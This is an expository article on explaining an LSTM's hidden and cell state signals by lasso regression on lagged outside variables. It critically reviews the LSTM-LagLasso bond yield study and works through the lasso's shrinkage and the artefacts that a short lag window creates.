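# Explaining a recurrent network's internal signals by sparse regression on lagged outside variables

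## Recurrent networks, lagged variables and the lasso

A recurrent neural network is a machine-learning model for ordered data, such as daily prices or the words of a sentence. It processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers from each step to the next, so today's output can depend on inputs from weeks ago. Training determines how these numbers behave but does not label them. In a network that forecasts bond yields, for example, one of them may climb for two years and then stay flat for six months, and the model contains no description of what the climb was related to.

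An internal signal is the record of one such number over time. An analyst can regress it on present and past values of outside variables such as central bank rates or the gold price. There may be hundreds of candidates, so the analyst usually uses a lasso, which gives many of them a weight of exactly zero and leaves a shorter list. *Long short-term memory networks and laglasso for bond yield forecasting* (Nunes, Gerding and colleagues, 2020) did this for a network that forecasts the 10-year euro government bond yield. Its version, LSTM-LagLasso, is the best known.

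### A network with one unit

The smallest recurrent network has a single unit. At each time step t it takes in a number x(t) and updates its state h(t):

```
h(t) = a h(t−1) + b x(t)
```

The weight b sets how strongly the new input counts, and a sets how much of the old state survives. The same equation holds one step earlier, so h(t−1) equals a h(t−2) + b x(t−1). Putting that in, and going on backwards to a start at zero, gives

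```
h(t) = b x(t) + a b x(t−1) + a² b x(t−2) + a³ b x(t−3) + …
```

The right-hand side no longer contains the state, so h is a weighted sum of present and past inputs. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on. Someone who had records of h and x but did not know a or b could estimate these weights by regressing h on the present and past values of x. This is why lagged variables are the natural ones to try when explaining an internal signal.

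In larger networks, a and b are matrices, and the unrolling works the same way. Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson (2026), in *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the output as a sum over inputs, where the input from k steps back is multiplied by the recurrent weights k times. *Linear Recurrent Units for Sequential Recommendation* (2023) builds a recommender system around a linear recurrence of this kind and unrolls it step by step.

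Some of the weights can be negative. Fokam and colleagues worked out where training leaves the recurrent weight (the a above) when successive inputs are correlated. In one simulation, each input mattered 0.6 times as much to the task as the one after it. With uncorrelated inputs the recurrent weight settled at 0.6. When neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.3 it settled at 0.41, at a correlation of 0.6 it went to zero, and at 0.9 it ended at −0.5. A correlated input already contains information about recent inputs, so the network has less to store. When a is negative, the unrolled weights alternate in sign, and the unit responds more to changes in the input than to its level. So if a regression on lagged inputs gives neighbouring days opposite signs, those signs may describe the unit correctly.

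Most recurrent networks also apply a nonlinear function to the result at each step, typically tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line (tanh 0.2 is 0.197), so the weighted sum remains a good approximation. Further from zero, tanh flattens (tanh 2 is 0.964), and the effect of one past input then depends on the others, a dependence that a regression with fixed weights cannot represent.

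### The LSTM

Plain recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant inputs. They multiply by the same weights at every step, and repeated multiplication either wipes a number out or blows it up: 0.9 to the fiftieth power is about 0.005, while 1.1 to the fiftieth is about 117. Nunes (2022), in *Machine Learning in Fixed Income Markets*, traces the same effect in the gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust the weights. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, in 1997 to get round it. The modern form has six equations:

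```
forget gate    f(t) = σ( W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f )
input gate     i(t) = σ( W_i x(t) + U_i h(t−1) + b_i )
input node     g(t) = tanh( W_g x(t) + U_g h(t−1) + b_g )
output gate    o(t) = σ( W_o x(t) + U_o h(t−1) + b_o )
cell state     c(t) = f(t) ⊗ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊗ g(t)
hidden state   h(t) = o(t) ⊗ tanh( c(t) )
```

Every quantity on the left is a vector with one entry per unit. Training sets the matrices W and U and the constants b. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

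The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. Felix Gers and colleagues added it two years after the original 1997 design, having found that the network needed a way to reset itself on very long series. The input node produces a candidate value, which the input gate scales before it is added to the cell state. The output gate then sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

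The fifth equation is the one-unit network again, with the fixed weight a replaced by a forget gate that changes at every step. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?*, describe it as an autoregression (a regression of a series on its own past) with varying coefficients. When unrolled, the equation weights what entered five steps ago by the product of the five forget gates since then. If all five gates are at 0.9, 59% of it remains, but if one of them drops to 0.1, less than 7% does. A lagged regression has to replace these changing weights with a single number, which is a kind of average over the period.

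Zhao and colleagues also prove that an LSTM has short memory in the statistical sense, with the influence of the past decaying exponentially, if its forget gate stays below a fixed bound less than 1. They assume scaled inputs and a network that receives only past values of its target. The result gives some support for regressing on a limited number of lags, but not much, because exponential decay can be slow. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, the cell takes 69 steps to lose half of what it holds.

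The LSTM passes two vectors from one time step to the next, the cell state and the hidden state, and the hidden state is also its output. Nunes and colleagues call the cell state the model's long-term memory and the hidden state its short-term memory. The two can look quite different for the same unit because the cell state has no fixed bounds, while the hidden state always lies between −1 and 1. A rise in the cell state from 3 to 4 changes the hidden state by less than half a percent. And when the output gate is near zero, a unit can hold a large value in its cell state while its hidden state stays near zero.

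An internal signal is the value over time of one unit's hidden state, cell state or gate. Gates differ somewhat from the two states because, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, they control the flow of information but do not carry it themselves. An analyst who regresses a forget gate on interest rates is therefore studying when the unit discards its contents, not what those contents are.

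### Lags, own inputs and outside variables

The lag of a variable's value is the number of time steps between it and the signal it helps to explain. In daily data, lag 0 is the same day. The lag window is the set of lags that the analyst includes as candidates in the regression. With a window of lags 0 to 5, each variable supplies six columns of data, so ten variables supply sixty. The first five days drop out of the sample because they lack a full history.

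An own input is a variable that the network receives, and an outside variable is a measured variable that it does not receive. The LagLasso papers call outside variables "exogenous", which can be confusing because Zhao and colleagues use "exogenous input" for a variable that the network does receive.

Regressing an internal signal on the network's own inputs is a different task from regressing it on outside variables, even though the software is the same. In a trained network with a fixed starting state, the signal is an exact function of the history of the network's inputs. A regression on that history approximates this function, and its errors come from using too few lags or from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear relation. Arras and colleagues also use the network's own inputs, but their technique works backwards through a trained LSTM and divides each prediction among its inputs.

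A regression on an outside variable does not approximate a function that the network computes, because the network never receives that variable. If the network receives only bond yields, changing the gold price while holding the yields fixed leaves the signal exactly the same. The gold price can get a weight only because it moves together with the yields. Suppose that a one-unit network copies its input, so that h(t) = x(t), and that this input follows some outside variable z with a delay of two days. A regression of h on the lags of z will put its weight on lag 2 because of this delay in the market, even though the unit has no memory.

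Nunes and colleagues deliberately chose outside variables for the regression and left out the yield that their network received. They reasoned that if training had extracted meaningful features, those features should correlate with economic information that the learning algorithm never had. Such correlations are reasonable to look for, but they are a weaker finding than they may sound, because a unit that only copied the yield would also correlate with plenty of economic information.

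### The lasso

Ordinary linear regression picks the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible, and in practice it gives every candidate some weight, however useless the candidate. The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, adds a charge for the size of the weights. It looks for the weights w that minimise

```
(1/2n) Σ_t ( s(t) − Σ_j w_j x_j(t) )²  +  γ Σ_j |w_j|
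```

Here s is the internal signal, n is the number of time steps, and each x_j is one variable at one lag. The penalty γ sets how strongly the lasso shrinks the weights. When γ is zero, the result is ordinary regression, and when γ is large enough, every weight is zero.

Nunes and colleagues write the same objective without the factor 1/2n, which changes the scale of the penalty but nothing of substance. Over 3,000 time steps, a penalty of 0.2 in the formula above corresponds to 1,200 in theirs. Penalties from different papers or software packages can be compared only after checking which form each uses.

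The case of a single regressor shows where the exact zeros come from. Give x a mean of zero and a variance of one, centre the signal as well, and write c for the covariance between them. Ordinary regression would set w = c. Apart from a constant, the lasso objective becomes

```
½ (w − c)² + γ |w|
```

For positive w, the slope of this curve is w − c + γ, which is zero at w = c − γ. With a covariance of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.2, the weight is therefore 0.3. If the covariance is only 0.15, the slope is 0.05 just to the right of w = 0 and −0.35 just to the left, so the curve rises in both directions away from zero and its lowest point is the corner at zero. The same happens for any covariance between −0.2 and 0.2. This rule, which moves the ordinary weight towards zero by γ and stops at zero, is called soft-thresholding. *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (Friedman, Hastie and colleagues, 2007)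 gives the short derivation.

The lasso can set weights to exactly zero because its penalty has a corner there. Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes squared weights, and a square is flat at zero. With a penalty of ½γw², the two covariances would give weights of 0.417 and 0.125, both smaller than without a penalty but neither of them zero. The lasso also shrinks each weight it keeps by 0.2, so a lasso weight understates the strength of the relation.

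Soft-thresholding applies to each regressor separately only when the regressors are uncorrelated. For correlated regressors, Friedman and colleagues describe a simple procedure that takes one regressor at a time, subtracts from the signal whatever the others currently explain, soft-thresholds the regressor's covariance with the remainder, and cycles through the list until the weights stop changing. Suppose a second regressor has a covariance of 0.45 with the signal, which would give it a weight of 0.25 on its own. If its correlation with the first regressor is 0.9, the first regressor's weight of 0.3 already accounts for 0.27 of that covariance. The remaining 0.18 is below the penalty of 0.2, so the second regressor's weight is zero. Neighbouring lags of a slow-moving series are correlated in this way.

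All of this assumes standardised data, meaning that the analyst has subtracted each variable's mean and divided by its standard deviation. Without that step, the lasso's choice of variables would depend on their units of measurement. Bond yields in the data of Nunes and colleagues mostly stay below 6, while several share indices run above 10,000. A variable with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect, and the lasso penalises large weights, so it would favour the indices. After standardising, a weight of 0.3 means that the fitted signal rises by 0.3 of its standard deviation when that regressor rises by one of its own and the others stay fixed. Standardising the signal as well makes a network unit that hardly moves look as important as one that swings widely.

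### Post-hoc explanation and faithfulness

A lasso fitted to an internal signal is a post-hoc explanation, which describes a model after training without changing it. Such explanations can be convincing and wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, separates plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For an internal signal, the "reasoning process" is the six equations with their trained weights, so faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes.

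An explanation can be true of the task and still be unfaithful to the network. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition of faithfulness that includes a warning not to confuse it with a correct account of the task itself. The warning applies well to economic variables. Any bond trader would agree that long-dated German bond futures move with the 10-year yield, but that was true before anyone trained a network, so it doesn't show that the network uses the yield.

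Faithfulness has no agreed formal measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls this an open validation problem, since researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies that may disagree. Faithfulness is easier to check in an LSTM with a handful of units than in a language model, because the LSTM's equations are short enough to write down and an analyst can rerun them with altered inputs.

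People who run such a regression usually want to know which measured variables, at which delays, are associated with a unit's activity. A lasso on lagged outside variables can identify these associations, but whether the variables help produce the activity is a separate question.

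## The LagLasso procedure and the bond yield study

LagLasso began as a forecasting method that did not involve neural networks. In *Modeling the S&P 500 index using the Kalman filter and the LagLasso*, Mahler (2009) tried to predict whether the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, would rise or fall from one month to the next. Mahler smoothed a pool of economic and financial variables with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for separating a signal from noise, and then used a type of lasso to select predictors from the pool together with their lags. A simple trading rule based on the predictions gave promising results on past data.

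Researchers at the University of Southampton later used the method to explain the forecast errors of simple models and then the internal signals of an LSTM.

### Explaining forecast errors

Montesdeoca Bermúdez (2020), in *On Quantifying the Role of Exogenous Macro-Economic Information in Machine Learning*, describes the original procedure, Kalman-LagLasso, in detail. It starts with an autoregression that forecasts a series from its own last few values. The weights θ can drift over time, and the Kalman filter re-estimates them at every step. With three past values, the calculation is

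```
forecast    p(t)  = θ₁ x(t−1) + θ₂ x(t−2) + θ₃ x(t−3)
residual    r(t)  = x(t) − p(t)
update      new θ = old θ + k(t) r(t)
```

The vector k(t) is the Kalman gain, which sets how far each residual, or forecast error, moves the weights. In the simplest case, with one past value and a weight of 0.9, a last value of 100 gives a forecast of 90. If the next value is 93, the residual is 3, and a gain of 0.002 raises the weight to 0.906. The gain is larger when the weights are still uncertain and smaller when the observations are noisy.

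The residual is the part of the series that its own past did not predict. A lasso then regresses the residual on outside variables and their lags, using the same objective as for an internal signal. If the oil price gets a nonzero weight in this regression, it helps account for movements in the index that the index's own past did not predict.

Mahler used seven outside variables and let each enter at only one lag. Nunes and colleagues describe an algorithm that added terms one at a time and, after picking one lag of a variable, removed that variable's other lags from consideration. The pseudo-code in Montesdeoca Bermúdez's thesis has no such rule and keeps every lag with a non-zero weight. The thesis also justifies filtering the outside variables first, on the grounds that stock indices respond more to an economic variable's movements around its trend than to the variable itself.

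Montesdeoca Bermúdez and Mahesan Niranjan, a co-author of the bond yield study, used the method to compare Bitcoin with the S&P 500. They expected the two to depend on different variables, because a stock index reflects the profits and dividends of its companies, while a cryptocurrency has no underlying business. The data ran from August 2011 to early 2019 and contained 34 outside variables, including American economic series, foreign stock indices, exchange rates and statistics from the Bitcoin network such as transaction fees. They fitted an autoregression on three past values to each price series and used each outside variable at three lags.

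On daily data the lasso kept 23 terms for Bitcoin and 28 for the S&P 500, where a term is one variable at one lag. The two lists differed, as did those from monthly data. A comparison of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, with the Dow Jones index also showed a clear difference. Montesdeoca Bermúdez concluded that cryptocurrency prices respond mainly to the sentiments and aims of traders.

The result supports little beyond the claim that the lists differ. The counts of 23 and 28 terms depend on a penalty chosen by eye, at a flat stretch in the plot of terms against penalty, and the thesis describes this choice as one of convenience. The candidates also included no direct measure of trader sentiment, so the regression could not have found any effect of it. Nunes later summarised the comparison as showing that economic variables explain stock indices far better than cryptocurrencies. The counts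 do not show this, because they are close and because the number of terms in a regression does not measure how well it fits.

Any two price series might produce different lists. A companion analysis gives some idea of how much stock indices differ from each other. It applied the method to monthly values of the S&P 500, London's FTSE 100 and Tokyo's Nikkei from 1996 to 2018, with 15 outside variables. The number of terms again varied, with 10 for the S&P 500, 14 for the FTSE 100 and 7 for the Nikkei, but industrial production, the oil price and the yield on 20-year bonds had the most influence in all three. Stock indices therefore seem to have something in common under this method, which makes the contrast with Bitcoin a little more convincing.

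### From forecast errors to internal signals

Nunes and colleagues kept the lasso but used an LSTM as their main model instead of a linear autoregression. They regressed the LSTM's states instead of its forecast errors because they wanted to know what information these internal signals contain. Forecast errors are unsuitable for this because they consist of what the model missed.

If the oil price has a large weight in explaining an internal signal, it overlaps with information that the model already had. If it helped to explain the model's forecast errors instead, it would carry information that the model lacked, and adding it as an input might improve the forecasts. Nunes and colleagues suggest that their method could also be used to select variables for forecasting. That may work for a different model, but a large weight is a poor reason to add a variable to the same LSTM.

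The published algorithm has twelve steps. In slightly simpler words, they are:

```
 1   extract the hidden state and cell state signals;
     make each one the target of its own regression
 2   choose the number of lags
 3   put the outside variables into a matrix M
 4   add the lags of every variable to get a larger matrix X
 5   standardise all the variables and the target
 6   for each penalty γ from the smallest to the largest:
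 7       run the lasso
 8       note which weights are not zero
 9   end of the loop
10   choose γ, using the number of variables kept and the error
11   run the lasso again with this γ
12   list the variables and lags with non-zero weights
```

Step 1 can use any signal in an LSTM. Besides the two states, Nunes and colleagues extracted the forget gate, the output gate and the product of the input gate and input node, which is the amount that the unit adds to its cell state. They ran the lasso only on the states because everything that reaches the next time step passes through them, and they used the gates to confirm the results. Each state of each unit gets a separate regression, so a network with three units requires six. The selected variables can therefore differ between units, which matters if the units have different functions.

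For step 2 they chose six lags, from lag 0 to lag 5, to match the six-day sequences that their network received. Nunes adds that six days cover a working week plus one day of the week before, and that earlier work had used windows of about this size. Steps 3 and 4 are bookkeeping, but the matrix X becomes large, with 948 columns for 158 outside variables.

Mahler would have applied a Kalman filter to the variables at this point, but Nunes and colleagues deliberately did not. The filter is best suited to sensor data. A thermometer reading, for example, is the true temperature plus an instrument error, and calibration can establish the usual size of that error. A closing price has no instrument error. They saw apparent noise in a market as the combined effect of many influences, including news and traders' reactions to it, so they expected filtering to remove some of that effect.

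This argument is reasonable for prices, but it does not address Montesdeoca Bermúdez's reason for filtering, which concerns trends rather than measurement error. Nunes and colleagues also apply the argument to economic statistics, where it is weaker because figures such as the unemployment rate usually come from surveys and have measurement error.

Step 5 puts the variables and the target on one scale, which also makes the weights comparable across the six regressions.

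Steps 6 to 10 test a range of values for the penalty γ. As γ rises, the number of variables falls and the fit gets worse. Nunes and colleagues hoped to find a range where the number of variables was stable, but it fell quickly at first and then more slowly, without clearly levelling off. They chose γ = 1.0 because the error began to grow faster above it, though this value is hard to interpret without the exact scaling of the objective. Steps 11 and 12 produce the final list of variables. Unlike in Mahler's procedure, a variable can appear at several lags, because Nunes and colleagues saw no reason to allow only one.

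### The data and the forecasting results

The study used daily closing values from the Bloomberg database for January 1999 to April 2017, a total of 4,779 days. The period begins with the launch of the euro and includes the 2008 financial crisis, the European debt crisis and several rounds of bond buying by central banks. The study forecast the 10-year euro government bond yield, which averaged 3.10%, with a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points, and mostly trended downwards. Nunes reports a p-value of 0.22 on the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, a standard test for stationarity, so the data do not rule out that the yield wanders without returning to a fixed average.

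The full list has 159 variables, covering government and corporate bonds, shares, currencies, commodities and volatility, plus economic indicators from several regions. Some are calculated from others, such as moving averages and the difference (or spread) between two yields.

Many of the economic indicators are published monthly or less often. Nunes used final figures rather than the preliminary ones that traders see first, and turned them into daily series by repeating each value until the next one arrived. The lags of a monthly variable are therefore almost identical. In a month with 21 trading days, lag 0 and lag 5 differ on only five. When the lasso picks one lag of US industrial production over another, the choice rests on very few days.

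Nunes and colleagues first tested whether an LSTM could forecast this yield well. The network had 100 units, and its only input was the yield's own past values, in sequences of 6, 21 or 61 days. They compared it with a feedforward network, which has no state and treats each past value as a separate input. The feedforward network had 10 hidden units and received the last six yields. They retrained all models at every time step on a moving window of 3,000 days.

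All models did about equally well at predicting the next day. At a horizon of 5 days after that (six steps ahead), the LSTM with six-day sequences had a median squared error 25% lower than the feedforward network's. Its error was 14% lower at 10 days but 11% higher at 20 days. Longer sequences helped at the longer horizons. With 21 days of input, the LSTM's error was 34% lower at 5 days and 17% lower at 20 days. With 61 days, it was no lower at 5 days but 19% lower at 20 days.

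The LSTMs' errors also varied less from run to run. When the feedforward network was given the market and economic variables that a lasso had found relevant for each horizon, LSTMs with longer sequences of only the yield were nearly as accurate at 10 and 15 days. Nunes and colleagues conclude that memory can partly make up for missing market information. This conclusion is reasonable, and it suggests why someone might look for market information inside the network.

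But the network that made these forecasts was not the one they analyzed. A hundred units would have meant two hundred regressions, so they trained a three-unit LSTM for the signal analysis. Nunes counts 40,901 adjustable numbers in the large network. By the same count, a three-unit LSTM layer with one input has 60, plus four to turn its output into a forecast. Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2022 thesis reports how well the small network forecasts. The gains of 25% and 34% are therefore evidence about the large network only, and don't show whether the three units had learned anything useful about future yields.

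### The units that fall silent

The small network received six days of data and produced six days of forecasts, the last for the 5-day horizon. Nunes and colleagues trained it on three sets of inputs. The first contained only the 10-year yield. The second added a momentum indicator, which measures how far a price is from its 30-day average. The third combined the 10-year yield with the 5-year and 30-year yields.

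In the network that received only the 10-year yield, all three units roughly followed the yield for much of the time. In two periods, however, unit 1's hidden state and cell state stayed near zero, while units 2 and 3 became more active and tracked the yield more closely. Yields were low in both periods, at about 3.6 to 3.7% and below.

The gates explain this. During the silent periods, the product of unit 1's input gate and input node was close to zero, so almost nothing new entered its cell state. Its forget gate fell, which cleared what the cell state already held, and its output gate fell too. Both of these gates rose in units 2 and 3.

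With the momentum indicator as a second input, the same two periods appeared, though this time it was unit 3 that became mostly inactive. The unit numbers have no significance because the units are interchangeable before training. Two units seemed to follow the momentum indicator and one the yield. With three yields as inputs, the pattern was less clear, which Nunes and colleagues attributed to the strong correlation between the inputs. One unit was active while yields were above roughly 4.5% and much less active afterwards.

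They call this switching the most remarkable property of the signals and interpret it as specialisation, with different units covering different ranges of the yield. This finding has the most direct support of any in the study because it rests on the network's own equations and involves no outside variables. In the thesis, Nunes goes further and describes it as regime switching, in which the units presumably lock on to hidden market factors. The plots do not require this explanation. The functions σ and tanh both flatten out, so a unit can be silent at low yields simply because its input is low.

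### The selected variables

For the lasso, Nunes and colleagues used the network that received only the 10-year yield. The largest weights are given below as absolute values, so they do not show whether a relation was positive or negative. A zero means the lasso dropped the variable.

| Outside variable | Hidden, unit 1 | Hidden, unit 2 | Hidden, unit 3 | Cell, unit 1 | Cell, unit 2 | Cell, unit 3 |
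|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year German bond future | 0.674 | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.723 | 0.921 | 0.533 |
| 5-year euro swap rate | 0.398 | 0 | 0 | 0.258 | 0 | 0 |
| 30-year euro swap rate | 0.192 | 0.199 | 0.315 | 0.220 | 0 | 0.186 |
| 30-year euro government yield | 0 | 0.450 | 0.168 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 5-year euro government yield | 0 | 0.221 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.172 |
| Spread of 10-year and 30-year euro yields | 0 | 0.264 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.271 | 0.270 |
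| 5-day average of the 10-year euro yield | 0.247 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.525 | 0 | 0 |
| 200-day average of the 30-year euro yield | 0.298 | 0 | 0 | 0.273 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-month Euribor future, 4th contract | 0 | 0.177 | 0.248 | 0 | 0 | 0.212 |
| Gold future | 0.193 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.168 | 0.109 | 0.051 |

The 30-year German bond future, a contract on long-dated German government debt, has the largest weight in five of the six regressions and reaches 0.921 for the cell state of unit 2. A swap rate is the fixed rate that banks exchange for a floating one, and it moves closely with government yields of the same maturity. The Euribor future reflects what traders expect short-term interest rates to be in about a year. Apart from gold, the variables in the table are all interest rates or bond prices. The European Central Bank's main lending rate barely reached the table's threshold of 0.15, and only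 in one unit.

The hidden and cell states shared 79.3% of the selected variables, and the cell state had three more selected variables than the hidden state. All three units shared 24.7% of the variables for the hidden state and 21.4% for the cell state.

These figures are consistent with the lasso picking 81 variables for the hidden state and 84 for the cell state, with 73 in both and 92 in total, since 73 of 92 is 79.3%, 20 of 81 is 24.7%, and 18 of 84 is 21.4%. If so, the three units together used about half of the available variables. Nunes had expected a meaningful signal to need only a few economic variables. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that the signals are complex and take many variables to explain, but they do not count this against the method.

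The high overlap of 79.3% is expected, because the hidden state depends directly on the cell state and the two signals usually rise and fall together. The large differences in some weights are more surprising. For unit 2, the 30-year yield has a weight of 0.450 in the hidden state and zero in the cell state, while the bond future has 0.287 in the hidden state and 0.921 in the cell state. When the 30-year yield rises, the price of a 30-year bond falls, so the two variables carry much the same information. The lasso can shift weight from one to the other after a small change in the target, as it tends to do with correlated regressors. The low overlap between units may partly have the same cause, which would make it weaker evidence of specialisation than it appears.

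Lags 0, 1 and 5 mattered most. Nunes and colleagues read lag 5 as a sign of some weekly rhythm, since a week has five trading days. However, lag 5 is also the oldest lag in the window.

### How Nunes and colleagues interpret the results

The signals correlated with economic variables that the network had never received, as Nunes and colleagues had expected of meaningful features. After a check against random numbers, they were satisfied that the fit was not due to chance. They conclude that the LSTM captures economically relevant information and keeps it in its long-term and short-term memory. They also suggest that the signals' match with economic variables is why the forecasts are good.

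They also find the selected variables interesting in themselves. Forecasting models for bonds have traditionally relied on central bank rates, inflation, growth and unemployment. The lasso picked several such variables, including US consumer prices without food and energy, US industrial production and euro area unemployment. But it gave most of the larger weights to variables that these models use less often.

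The study offers financial explanations for these variables. The long bond future is highly sensitive to interest rates and reacts to news almost at once. The 5-year and 30-year yields often move first when the yield curve (the line connecting the yields of bonds with different maturities) becomes flatter or steeper around the 10-year point. The list also includes the European Central Bank's long-term lending to banks, which fits a period when central banks were intervening heavily in bond markets, and the OECD's leading indicators, which are designed to give early warning of economic turning points.

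These explanations make sense as a description of the bond market, and the method found variables that move with a unit, as it was meant to. But the explanations would fit just as well if the unit only copied the yield. In an earlier chapter of the thesis, Nunes used a lasso to find predictors of the 10-year yield itself, without an LSTM. Apart from the yield's own last value, the most persistent predictors were the 5-year yield, the 10-year swap rate and the future on 10-year German bonds. These are closely related to the variables that the lasso later selected for the internal signals.

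In the 2020 paper, Nunes and colleagues removed the 10-year yield from the regression, so it could not get a weight. Their observation that the 5-year and 30-year maturities came out as more important than the 10-year maturity can therefore mislead, because it can only concern other 10-year instruments, such as the swap rate. They suggest that the 10-year maturity came out as less important because the network already knew the 10-year yield.

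### Where the paper and the thesis differ

The 2022 thesis repeats the study with the same numbers but describes it differently in two places, one of which is the list of variables left out of the regression. In 2020, Nunes and colleagues reported excluding only the 10-year yield and its lags. In the thesis, Nunes reports excluding every variable from the three sets of inputs, which would also remove the momentum indicator and the 5-year and 30-year yields. Yet the table in the thesis still contains the 5-year and 30-year yields, with the same weights as in 2020. The results therefore match the 2020 description, and a reader who wants to reproduce them should follow that one.

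Even so, the exclusion was incomplete. The candidates still included the 5-day average of the 10-year yield, which is the mean of the network's own input over the last five days. Its weight of 0.525 is the second largest for the cell state of unit 1. The candidates also included the 30-year yield and its spread to the 10-year yield, and the difference between these two is exactly the 10-year yield. Both have sizeable weights for the hidden state of units 2 and 3, but the table omits the signs needed to tell whether they combined in this way.

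The two accounts also differ on what the table's weights represent. In 2020, Nunes and colleagues described the table as listing variables with an absolute weight of at least 0.15. Nunes later described the same figures as the sum of each variable's absolute weights over all six time steps. The later description is more plausible because the table gives one number per variable and no lag, although many variables had non-zero weights at several lags.

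This affects the interpretation of 0.921, the largest number in the study. If it is a single weight, a rise of one standard deviation in the bond future would go with a rise or fall of 0.921 standard deviations in the signal. If it is a sum of absolute weights, it might consist of +0.5 at lag 0 and −0.421 at lag 1. A lasting rise of one standard deviation in the bond future would then shift the signal by only 0.079 standard deviations, and the signal would mostly reflect the future's daily changes. The sum could equally consist of six weights with the same sign, and the signal would then follow the future's level. Nunes and colleagues plotted absolute values because they considered the size of a weight more relevant than its sign, but when a variable has several lags, its combined effect also depends on the signs.

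### What the descriptions leave open

The algorithm is easy to program, but anyone repeating the study would have to guess several details. The most important is whether the plotted signals come from a single trained network. Nunes and colleagues retrained the model at every time step for the forecasts, and they list the same 3,000-day moving window for the three-unit network. If they retrained that network too, each signal is a sequence of values from thousands of slightly different networks.

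Retraining from random starting weights would probably have made the signals discontinuous, because unit 3 could take over unit 1's role from one day to the next. The plots show long continuous movements, which suggests either one network throughout or a network that continued each day from the previous day's weights. The thesis does describe updating the weights at every time step. If the weights were updated this way, unit 1 might have become inactive because its weights changed and not because the yield fell. The wording in the 2020 paper allows both readings, since it describes the switching as happening during learning in one place and through time in another.

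It is also unclear whether the state resets to zero before each six-day sequence. If it does, a signal can depend only on the last six yields. Lags 0 to 5 would then cover the network's whole memory, which would be a good reason to choose them, but the weights of 0.298 and 0.273 on a 200-day average could not reflect anything in the unit's memory. If the state carries over, older yields can still affect the signal, and six lags may be too few.

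Sequences that start on successive days overlap, so the same day is the last step of one sequence and the first step of another. If the state were reset before each sequence, that day would have two different states, one built up over six days and the other over one. To get a single value per day, Nunes and colleagues must have chosen a position in the sequence, but they do not say which.

Finally, neither document specifies whether the error used to choose the penalty was measured on the same days used to fit the lasso. A regression with up to 948 columns can fit those days closely and still predict new ones badly, so the answer affects how far the published fit can be trusted.

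## Choosing how many lags and which ones

Before running the lasso, the analyst has to decide how long the lag window should be and how the regression will select among the lags in it. Nunes and colleagues included lags 0 to 5 of every outside variable and did not limit how many the lasso could keep. The one-unit network, h(t) = a h(t−1) + b x(t), is simple enough that we can work out how these choices affect the result.

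### How much of a signal six lags can explain

Suppose first that the input is white noise, meaning that its values on different days are uncorrelated, and give it a variance of one. The input from k days ago then contributes b²a²ᵏ to the variance of the signal, and all past inputs together contribute b²/(1 − a²). A regression on K lags, from lag 0 to lag K − 1, captures the first K of these contributions, so the share it explains is

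```
share explained = 1 − a^(2K)
```

The table gives this share for windows of 6, 21 and 61 days, the sequence lengths that Nunes and colleagues used for their forecasts.

| Share of the old state kept each day (a) | 6 lags | 21 lags | 61 lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 72% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.98 | 22% | 57% | 91% |

Six lags are enough for a unit that forgets half of its state every day but far too few for one that forgets 2%. These figures are upper limits because they are for a regression on the unit's own input. An outside variable that is only correlated with that input will explain less.

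Real inputs are rarely white noise. If inputs k days apart have a correlation of 0.95^k, six lags explain 90% of the signal at a = 0.9 and 43% at a = 0.98. The fit is better than with white noise because recent values contain information about older ones, so a regression can fit well even though its window is much shorter than the unit's memory.

### The weight that collects on the last lag

The older inputs do not simply disappear from such a regression. Take a = 0.9 and b = 1, so the true weights decline from 1 at lag 0 to 0.59 at lag 5 and carry on declining after that. The regression has no column for lag 6. The best available guess of the input at lag 6 is 0.95 times the input at lag 5, the best guess at lag 7 is 0.95² times it, and the other columns add nothing to these guesses. Lag 5 therefore receives its own weight plus a share of every weight beyond the window. With ρ for the correlation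 of 0.95, this comes to

```
weight on lag 5 = a⁵ + a⁶ρ + a⁷ρ² + …
                = a⁵ / (1 − aρ)
                = 0.590 / 0.145
                = 4.07
```

| | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Lag 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the network | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Weight in the regression | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 4.07 |

Anyone who plotted the second row would conclude that something important happens after five days, although nothing in the network does.

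A lasso penalty shrinks this peak but doesn't remove it. With the signal and the input standardised and the squared error scaled by 1/(2n), a penalty of 0.2 leaves a weight of 0.39 on lag 5 and between 0.07 and 0.10 on each of lags 1 to 4. The weight on lag 0, the most important input in the network, drops to 0.02.

### Is lag 5 a weekly effect?

The weekly rhythm that Nunes and colleagues read into lag 5, the last lag in their window, therefore has a rival explanation. The bond yield is more persistent than the input in this example, so omitted lags could produce the same peak. (The weights on lags 0 and 1 need no such explanation, since any unit that responds to recent inputs would produce them.)

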